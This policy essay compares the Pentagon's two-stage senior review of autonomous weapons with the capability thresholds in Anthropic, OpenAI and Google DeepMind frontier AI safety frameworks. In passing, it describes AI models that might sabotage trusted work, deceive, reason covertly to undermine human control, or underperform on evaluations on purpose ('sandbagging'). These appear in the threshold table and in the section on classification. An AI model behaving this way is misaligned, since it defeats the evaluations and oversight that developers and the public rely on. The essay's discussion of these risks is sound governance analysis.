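# Senior approval of autonomous weapons compared with frontier AI release reviews

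## The two kinds of approval and where they came from

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before operational use. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out this double approval, known as the senior review. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have written comparable checkpoints into their own policies, usually called safety frameworks, which set out what must happen before a model with dangerous abilities goes any further.

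In both cases an organization has written a rule to slow itself down. Such a rule may not stop the organization from doing something it badly wants to do.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the military directive and called for annual reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to June 5, which puts the deadline at September 3. No new text was publicly known by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

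### How a weapon gets from research to the field

An American weapon usually starts as research, in which engineers develop the underlying technology and build and try out prototypes before the department commits to a product. For a major program, the department commits at Milestone B, the decision that moves a project from "technology maturation and risk reduction" into formal development. Other programs enter formal development after the preliminary design review that ends the maturation phase. Engineers then check whether the system meets its specifications (developmental testing), and troops use it in conditions as realistic as the testers can manage (operational testing). Lawyers review whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The last step is fielding, when the weapon enters operational use.

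Weapons go through testing and legal review whether or not they are autonomous. The directive describes the senior review as "supplementary" to those requirements and places it at two points. The first approval comes just before formal development and is based on a design and the plans for testing it. The second comes just before fielding and is based on the test results.

According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive does not regulate research, prototyping or experimentation, so none of this work has to wait for the first approval. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he knows the text well and has some stake in its reputation. On his reading, a team could build and fly a working autonomous weapon before any of the three officials had heard of it. But the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype,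 so a commander cannot properly skip the second approval by calling the weapon a demonstration.

### What the 2012 directive was for

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012. Its purpose was to minimize failures "that could lead to unintended engagements," as quoted in a Federation of American Scientists note that month. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes include coding errors, broken communications, operators misreading the machine, and enemies jamming or spoofing the sensors.

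A few months earlier the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had urged it to use autonomy "more aggressively." The directive makes more sense as a set of conditions for doing that than as an attempt to keep autonomy out. Under the 2023 text, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own announcement, reports that the rewrite left the core of the directive unchanged and responded to changes in technology, the security environment and the department's structure.

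The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop," meaning a person who approves each attack. Many people nevertheless believe that it does, including some officers whose job was to develop weapons. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) quotes an Army colonel who set requirements for counter-drone systems and thought that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. A four-star general said much the same about lethal force against people. The colonel's mistake was serious because the directive allowed the applications he thought forbidden and expressly exempted them from the senior review.

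The confusion continued after the 2023 rewrite. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, still explains that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says that people routinely conflate the categories of autonomous weapon.

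### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does require a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said that no single level fits every case, and that the right one can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and take responsibility for that decision. They need not control the weapon manually.

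The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, shows how this works. Normally a person controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun engages them by itself. In Horowitz's account there are two human judgments here: a commander has authorized the system to protect the ship, and an operator has decided that the moment for automatic mode has come. (As a defensive system the Phalanx does not need the senior review at all.)

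In Horowitz's next case, a pilot fires a missile into airspace where radio links do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks this meets the standard because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the weapon, as happens with today's radar-guided missiles. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because a ground battle contains so many kinds of objects and people that the tank would probably need heavy oversight and a narrow mission. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

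Critics such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ask instead for "meaningful human control." The US government has consistently rejected the phrase, arguing that it implies a degree of supervision that even many existing guided weapons lack. This is a good answer to a demand for constant supervision, but a weaker one to the worry that a judgment made long before an attack is hardly a judgment about that attack if the situation has since changed. The directive partly addresses this worry by requiring the system to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator.

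Still, the text does not specify how much judgment is required, so the three officials have to decide what is enough. A strict reviewer and a lax one could both comply with it. A Senate committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would put the same wording into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would not make the wording more precise. US policy refers to a human "in the loop" only for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping one for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

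### Frontier models and the if-then pattern

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer has no complete list of the model's abilities in advance and learns about them by testing. Useful abilities can come with harmful ones. For example, a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws is likely to be good at finding flaws to exploit.

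In 2023 no US law set rules for how companies should review frontier AI releases. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which describes how the company meant to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks as its models grew more powerful. Both companies called their frameworks living documents, and Anthropic also hoped other developers would model their own policies on its policy.

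The frameworks share an if-then pattern. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, called the capability threshold, and says which safeguards that ability would require. It then tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before the company goes on to the next step, which may be further training, internal use or public release. The pattern is attractive because a company can commit to demanding safeguards while the danger is still hypothetical, without having to agree with its critics about when the danger will arrive.

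One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), restricted access to the unscreened model, and security against theft. Failing to rule out a danger can also be a trigger, as it was under OpenAI's framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

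The comparison relies mostly on three frameworks. Anthropic's is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025.

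Anthropic's policy no longer fits the if-then pattern as neatly as it did. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, in a separate column, what the whole industry ought to do. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

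How much this matters depends on the threshold. For the basic chemical and biological one, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better, and expects to meet the industry standard too. For AI systems that might sabotage the work they are trusted with, the industry column calls for a strong argument that they will not. In its own column, Anthropic expects to meet that standard but promises only to report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Such a report is useful, but publishing it does not prevent a company from going ahead.

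Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful one may set the pace, which could make the world less safe. That may well be right, but outsiders can no longer tell from the threshold alone what the company is obliged to do. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but that was never in doubt and does not require it to pause.

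### Where the comparison is uneven

The department buys weapons for its own forces to use. If a weapon fires on the wrong target, the victims may be American troops, and the department will be blamed for approving it. The department is not a neutral judge of weapons it wants, but its officials do not need to make a sale. An AI company sells access to its model, so if it refuses to approve a release, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

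A weapon also has a set mission, so reviewers can approve it for certain targets in certain surroundings and require a new review if either changes substantially. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, so the company that releases it is approving some that nobody there has thought of.

The two kinds of approval also guard against different risks. The directive is about weapons doing something their operators did not intend. Much of what the AI frameworks guard against is deliberate misuse, such as a user making a pathogen with a model's help. Only their thresholds for sabotage by the AI itself cover a risk close to the directive's. This difference affects when reviews need to happen. An autonomous weapon can sit in a hangar awaiting its second approval with little danger to anyone. A review only at release would be too late for an AI model, because a thief could already have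 copied it and the company's own staff may have relied on it heavily for a long time.

### What makes a review binding

A review is binding if failing it changes the outcome even when those in charge object. It is nominal if the weapon or model would have gone ahead in the same form regardless, however many people signed. Outsiders rarely see what would have happened without the review, but they can look for three signs: recorded refusals or redesigns, real consequences for anyone who bypasses the review, and enough information available to outsiders to tell whether the organization followed its rule.

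When Allen wrote in 2022, no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through the senior review, and he considered this perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor. He may be right, but his article also describes many officers who thought autonomous weapons were banned and so would have had no reason to seek approval. The absence of applications could mean that the review deterred weak proposals or that nobody understood it.

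Allen and Horowitz disagree about how demanding the review is. Allen counted 11 extra requirements in the 2012 text, each of which called for considerable evidence. Horowitz describes the current version as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should already be able to show. If Horowitz is right, a weapon that fails the senior review should have failed somewhere else first, and the review mainly adds a second look by officials outside the program. That second look could still be very useful if the officials are willing to reject weapons.

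In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. The argument is reasonable and the lapse was trivial, but the company faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The public has less information about the weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior defense officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so the public cannot tell how many systems should have gone through the review or how many did.

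## Which weapons and which AI models must be reviewed

Many weapons with some autonomy don't need review by the three officials. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the senior review only if a weapon falls within the directive's scope, counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, and qualifies for none of four exemptions. Whether a weapon meets these conditions depends mostly on how the military intends to use it. The AI companies start instead from what a model turns out to be able to do, regardless of intent.

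### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, as well as armed vehicles, ships and aircraft, with or without a crew. The force they use need not be lethal or even physical. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon.

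Some of these exclusions are obvious, such as the one for unguided bombs, which do not select targets. Others exempt systems that do act autonomously. A mine goes off without an operator choosing the victim. A program that broke into enemy computers and picked its own victims would not need the three officials' approval either, although hacking is one of the abilities that AI companies test for most closely. The exclusion for systems that are not weapons has become the most disputed of the seven because it may cover software that draws up lists of targets.

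### Who selects the target

Once activated, an autonomous weapon picks its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. An old weapon can therefore be autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars and arguably met the Pentagon's definition.

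A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to keep control over the decision about what to engage.

"Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous too, even if they lock on to a target only after launch. Crews firing missiles that lock on after launch must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the operator's intended targets when it switches on. Nobody supervises the missile after launch. Horowitz noted in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that such a missile sent to destroy a radar will do so even if the radar is on top of a school.

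A weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself is autonomous, not semi-autonomous, even if a person is watching and can stop it. The department calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In everyday debate, the person supervising it is "on the loop," while a person who selects each target or target group is "in the loop."

The Congressional Research Service's primer states that the senior review applies to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems," which is slightly imprecise. Under the directive, a weapon with only semi-autonomous modes never needs this review.

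### The four exemptions

The directive exempts these weapons from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, whatever kind of force they use, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks," meaning attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. The weapon must be defending either a fixed installation with people in it or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board. It may defend them over a network and need not be in the same place.
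3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in line with the department's separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so every such weapon within the directive's scope needs the review. Attacks on "materiel" can still hurt people. A crewed aircraft is presumably materiel, and shooting it down may well kill the pilot.

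Exempting the defense of crewed ships and bases is easy to justify because missiles may arrive faster than people can respond, and the crew will die if the defense is too slow. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the department added in 2023, is harder to justify on these grounds because losing an empty boat costs money but kills no one. It is also worded more loosely and doesn't mention local defense or time-critical attacks. But it still requires an operator to supervise the weapon, which by the department's definition means being able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The fourth exemption doesn't require supervision. It might cover a system that finds and jams enemy radios by itself, if the system does no physical damage.

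A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying it in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

### A hypothetical munition

Suppose the Army wants to develop a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on its target with an explosive charge. Each version of this hypothetical drone closely resembles a real weapon.

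An operator sees a tank on a screen and selects it. The munition follows the tank and dives, steering itself for the last part of the flight. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose this particular tank and the software only had to hit it. If the weapon has no other mode, it is exempt from senior review. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link.

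(b) The operator marks out an area and tells the munition to destroy any tank of one particular model that it finds there. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and says that a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank," does not count. The munition is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a type of target and left it to select the tank. It is also lethal and used to attack, so none of the exemptions applies and the Army must seek both approvals. The Army would need them even if the operator could watch and call off the strike, because the exemptions for supervised weapons are only for defense.

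Horowitz described nearly the same weapon to Schneider: a munition whose image classifier, trained on Russian tanks, checks one object after another until it finds a match.

(c) The munition normally attacks only tanks that the operator selects, but if the enemy jams its radio link, it searches the area for any tank of the chosen model. It needs the review, even though the Army might reasonably call it a semi-autonomous weapon with a backup. The directive expressly includes weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no autonomous mode. This applies even if the Army hopes never to use the backup. The rule seems right because the backup takes over when nobody can correct it.

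Under jamming, it matters whether the operator chose the target before the link failed. Horowitz says that some Ukrainian drones can continue to the target on their own if they lose their link in the last kilometer. If the operator had already chosen the target, this is only guidance, as in (a). If the drone instead picks something from a stored library of permitted targets, it is doing what the munition in (b) does.

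Real targets also move. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The formation was a specific target group at launch, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one. A strict reader would say that the operator's choice no longer applies, since the drones cannot easily tell those tanks from others of the same model. A service that wanted to avoid the review could say its weapon attacks formations, without specifying what the weapon does if a formation scatters.

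Suppose a Navy ship has guns and interceptors that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. These are also autonomous, because they select their targets. But the system is exempt from the review because the targets are missiles, the ship has a crew, the attack leaves little time to react, and an operator can stop the firing. If the Navy wanted the same software to pick out and destroy launchers on the shore, that would no longer count as local defense, and the system would need the review.

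### What the AI companies look for

The AI companies list dangerous abilities rather than uses. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two thresholds in each of three areas. A model is "High" if it could add to existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's come from the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

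| Company | Area | Ability that counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| Anthropic | Sabotage | Can act and deceive by itself to some degree, while people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems |
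| Anthropic | Automated research | Replaces or dramatically speeds up large, top research teams in fields that matter for international security |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create dangerous new ones, or does the whole job without people |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people |
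| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High: is worth a good mid-career research engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings |
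| Google DeepMind | AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of its research teams |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control | Reasons strategically and covertly enough to undermine human control |

The companies' lists of capabilities to review overlap a good deal but are not identical. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, choosing to handle it through its usage rules instead, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list. A model that was unusually good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger a review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

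Companies rely largely on judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. No test can safely measure directly whether a novice with a chatbot could make a biological weapon. Companies instead use exam questions, simulated attacks and trials in which people work through parts of a task with and without the model. OpenAI runs automated tests, then has experts study the model more closely where needed. An internal safety group then considers the results. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below the real threshold so that it has some warning before the next round of tests. Anthropic now relies on a written argument about the overall risk, partly because it found that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed the threshold.

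The frameworks also differ in how early they apply. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for those rated Critical. Its 2025 framework covers agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the public launch of a model that has reached a relevant threshold. It also requires one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is largely about internal use, since its own staff may rely on the model most heavily.

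### Intended use and measured ability

An advantage of basing review on intended use is that the test can be applied before anything is built. The Army knows what it wants a munition for when it writes the requirements, so it can work out then whether it will need approval. A company usually cannot know what a model can do until it has trained at least part of it. It can forecast the model's capabilities, but by the time it has a result worth acting on, it may already have a dangerous model on its computers.

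The companies could hardly copy the military's approach of using the developer's intentions to decide what needs review. Nobody intends a general-purpose chatbot to help make nerve gas, so that risk would never trigger a review.

The military would have trouble with the companies' approach too, because many weapons can do more by themselves than their users allow. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can reportedly find and track targets and carry out an entire mission. But an operator still has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If technical ability alone required the review, the three officials would have to examine many weapons whose operators choose every target.

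A weapon that is semi-autonomous only because of its operating rules can become autonomous when somebody changes the rules. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, says that a human operator carries out its strikes. But a 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. Inspecting the drone would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how its users set it up that day.

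The directive's ban on using an exempt weapon outside its exemption is meant to prevent such a change without approval. The ban works only if commanders know and follow it. I expect the temptation to break it to be greatest in a war with heavy jamming, where a drone that waits for an operator may be useless and already has the software to operate without one.

### Who does the classifying

The armed service that wants a weapon also decides whether the weapon needs the review. The directive makes the heads of the services and defense agencies responsible for submitting any weapon that requires approval. If they are unsure, they can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the department created when it rewrote the directive in 2023 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Its members represent the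 policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group gives this advice only when a service or agency requests it.

The directive has one safeguard against a service quietly exempting its own weapon. The department's acquisition chief must ensure that the rules for buying weapons require any exemption decision to be documented. This documentation should be done before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector can review the written decision later, and the officer who signs it may think harder about it. But the directive does not require anyone outside the service to agree.

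A service has a reason to read the exemptions broadly, since the review takes time and may end in a refusal. Officers can also read them too narrowly, as the Army colonel in Allen's article did when he thought exempt counter-drone systems were prohibited. The working group did not exist then, and today it could correct such a mistake only if the service asked.

An AI company has similar power over how its models are classified, and more ways to get the classification wrong. It designs the tests, decides how hard to push the model and interprets the results. A team that makes only a modest effort may miss an ability that a determined user would later bring out. The model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for research. Classifying a weapon doesn't carry that risk, though its designers may be vague about its intended use.

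OpenAI took a precaution with Astra against a danger it could not rule out, but the directive has no equivalent rule for weapons. Such a rule would send every weapon that might need review to the three officials, including the swarm chasing scattered tanks. Under the directive, a service that is unsure whether a weapon needs review may ask for advice or decide for itself.

### Software that picks the targets

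The 2023 definitions rest on the assumption that the important choice happens in or near the weapon. In 2026 critics questioned whether this was still true. Military software can now combine reports from many sensors, suggest targets and match a weapon to each one. Suppose such a program proposes 40 targets and an officer approves them all within a few minutes. On a plain reading of the directive, the officer has selected the targets and the missiles are semi-autonomous. The software may not count as a weapon. Nothing goes to the senior review, even though the program did most of what people would normally call choosing the targets.

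CSIS wants the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or is software commanding one. It argues that the directive already defines autonomy by function, so where the deciding software runs should not matter. This is convincing for a program that orders drones to attack without human approval, but it is less clear how to treat a program that only makes suggestions. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include much intelligence and planning software. That is in some tension with the rest of its paper, which urges the United States to build and field such software faster.

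Horowitz draws the line closer to the weapon. He told Schneider that a system which works only through the cloud can hardly power an autonomous weapon, because such weapons generally operate without a data link. That is true of a munition flying through jamming. But even when a weapon has a working link, there may be no person at the other end, because the command software that CSIS describes could send its own orders. Horowitz also sees risks in planning software. He worries more about senior leaders trusting their dashboards too much than about a rogue drone swarm, since the training and procedures that apply to troops may not apply to their leaders. The senior review, as now written, would not address that risk.

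Some members of Congress want the directive to cover planning software too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend it to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. This includes planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons for them and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" and said the Pentagon had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. However, the proposal is for guidelines, which would not necessarily require three officials to approve planning software twice.

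Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but expects it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. His concern is fair, particularly for the senior review. Its questions cover matters such as how long an engagement lasts and whether operators can switch the weapon off, and they would need rewriting for a program that helps a headquarters choose among hundreds of targets.

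In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire against American troops, and he requested answers by June 26. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, received a copy of the letter.

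Just Security proposes smaller changes. It would keep the current categories but specify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. This would settle the case of the scattered tanks without requiring the three officials to review every planning tool. The department would still have to decide how much a person must do for an approved list of targets to count as that person's selection.

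The White House memorandum that ordered the update does not settle the argument or define an autonomous weapon. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, which CSIS takes as support for covering the software as well as the munition. But it also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," which an official could cite just as easily for a narrower review.

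## What must be shown before approval, and when a new review is due

For a weapon that needs the senior review, the Department of Defense directive lists seven points for the three officials to verify before formal development and seven more before fielding. Most subjects come up twice, first as a design or a plan and later as something that exists and works. The last column of this table adds a rough judgment, not found in the directive, of whether a weapon could miss the standard so plainly that even officials who wanted it would struggle to approve it.

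| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding | Could a weapon clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over force | Equipment, doctrine and training demonstrably let them do so, and use the weapon lawfully | Rarely, because nobody has fixed the level |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended time and area, or else to stop or ask | No separate point | Yes, if it has no such limit |
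| Risk to others | Design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate point | Only if the designers ignored them |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures | Yes if a protection is missing, but "minimizes" is open |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that programmers can correct it quickly | Yes if tests are missing, but results have no pass mark |
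| Training | No separate point | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them | Yes, if there is none |
| Controls | No separate point | Trained operators can understand the weapon, see its status and switch it on and off | Yes |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will follow them | Hardly |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review | Yes, if there is no review |

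At the first checkpoint, the Army may have little more than drawings, a prototype and a test plan for its hypothetical drone, which searches a marked area for one model of tank. It has to explain how an operator sets the area and the time limit, what the drone does when time runs out, and what will keep it from hitting a tractor or an ambulance. The test plan must allow for an enemy who tries to jam, deceive or hack the drone.

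By the second checkpoint, the Army should have run those tests on the drone. The finished weapon must include the anti-tamper and cybersecurity protections, and soldiers must be able to work the controls. This last requirement is one of the best on either list because it is easy to check. The Army can give the drone to trained operators and see whether they know what it is about to do and can turn it off.

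The department's five AI principles are much vaguer. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An official seems unlikely to reject a weapon for being insufficiently equitable. "Governable" is more specific, since it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The directive's testing rules require more than the checklists. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior," meaning behavior that arises from interactions and that nobody designed into the system. They must also attack the system's software repeatedly and test the system against an enemy who adapts. The department's director of operational testing approves the operational test plans for major programs and others chosen for oversight. Smaller programs must also test realistically, but their plans don't need the director's approval.

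### Gaps in the second list

Officials must verify the limits on an attack and the risk to non-targets before development, but neither point is on the list of checks before fielding. This is odd, because both are easier to judge in a finished weapon than in a drawing. Testing should still cover the limits on an attack, because the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area. But officials don't have to verify this separately before fielding.

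On two other points, the officials verify only that lawyers have completed a review and that tests "assess" performance and reliability. Under a literal reading, a weapon could satisfy both points with an unfavorable legal opinion and poor test scores.

That reading would be perverse, and other parts of the directive count against it. The armed services may support only weapons that are lawful and meet the directive's standards, and the officials can reject a weapon that satisfies every item on the lists. Still, much depends on whether they are willing to do so.

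### How safe is safe enough

Neither list contains a failure rate. In the directive, "minimizing" failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, but those levels are not specified. The undersecretary for research must oversee research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," which implies that in 2023 the department did not yet have them all.

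There are decent reasons for not specifying an acceptable error rate. A rate that is acceptable for a missile that hunts radars at sea would be absurd for a drone in a city. Low rates also take many trials to demonstrate. If each realistic trial has a chance *p* of an unintended engagement, the chance of none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an unintended engagement. Few programs could afford that many with live munitions. Simulated trials are cheaper, and the directive encourages them for testing later changes, but a simulated enemy behaves only in ways its programmers thought of.

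These are arguments against setting one number for all weapons, but each weapon could still have its own. At the first checkpoint, the officials could agree on the results this drone must achieve, and at the second they could compare those with its actual results. The directive allows this, because it requires test plans to aim for a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement. But it does not require anyone to write down a pass mark before the results come in. Without one, officials could easily decide afterward that whatever the drone achieved was acceptable.

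The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately loose and has the same problem more severely. A weapon whose operator had no idea what it would attack should fail, but reviewers could argue either way about almost anything better than that.

### Legal review of new weapons

An armed service that wants a new or modified weapon must have lawyers review it, and the department's general counsel coordinates on the review.

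The international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The usual reading is that the state must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable abuse. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

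American lawyers traditionally ask whether the law specifically bans that kind of weapon, whether it is designed to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A laser designed to blind people permanently would clearly fail, however well it performed in testing. Most autonomous weapons are harder to judge because they are neither banned outright nor lawful everywhere. The tank-hunting drone might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town where it often mistakes buses for tanks. The lawyers reviewing it therefore need to know its error rates and how and where it will be used, and a sensible legal opinion would set many conditions.

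Nobody has a reliable count of the states that do such reviews. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but Article 36 does not require them to publish a review or even disclose that one took place. Counts published up to the late 2010s tended to find that about twenty states or fewer had a formal procedure. Others may review weapons informally. A state that buys all its weapons abroad has the same duty to review them as a state that makes its own, though it may have much less access to the software and test data.

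### What an AI company has to show

Before releasing a model, AI companies run capability evaluations, which test whether it could help with something dangerous, and safeguard tests, which check whether its protections hold when someone tries to get around them. They then publish some of the results in a system card, which covers a particular model, or in a broader risk report. In a safety case, a company goes further and uses the evidence to argue that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

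OpenAI now has something close to the Pentagon's two checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can halt training or withhold the release.

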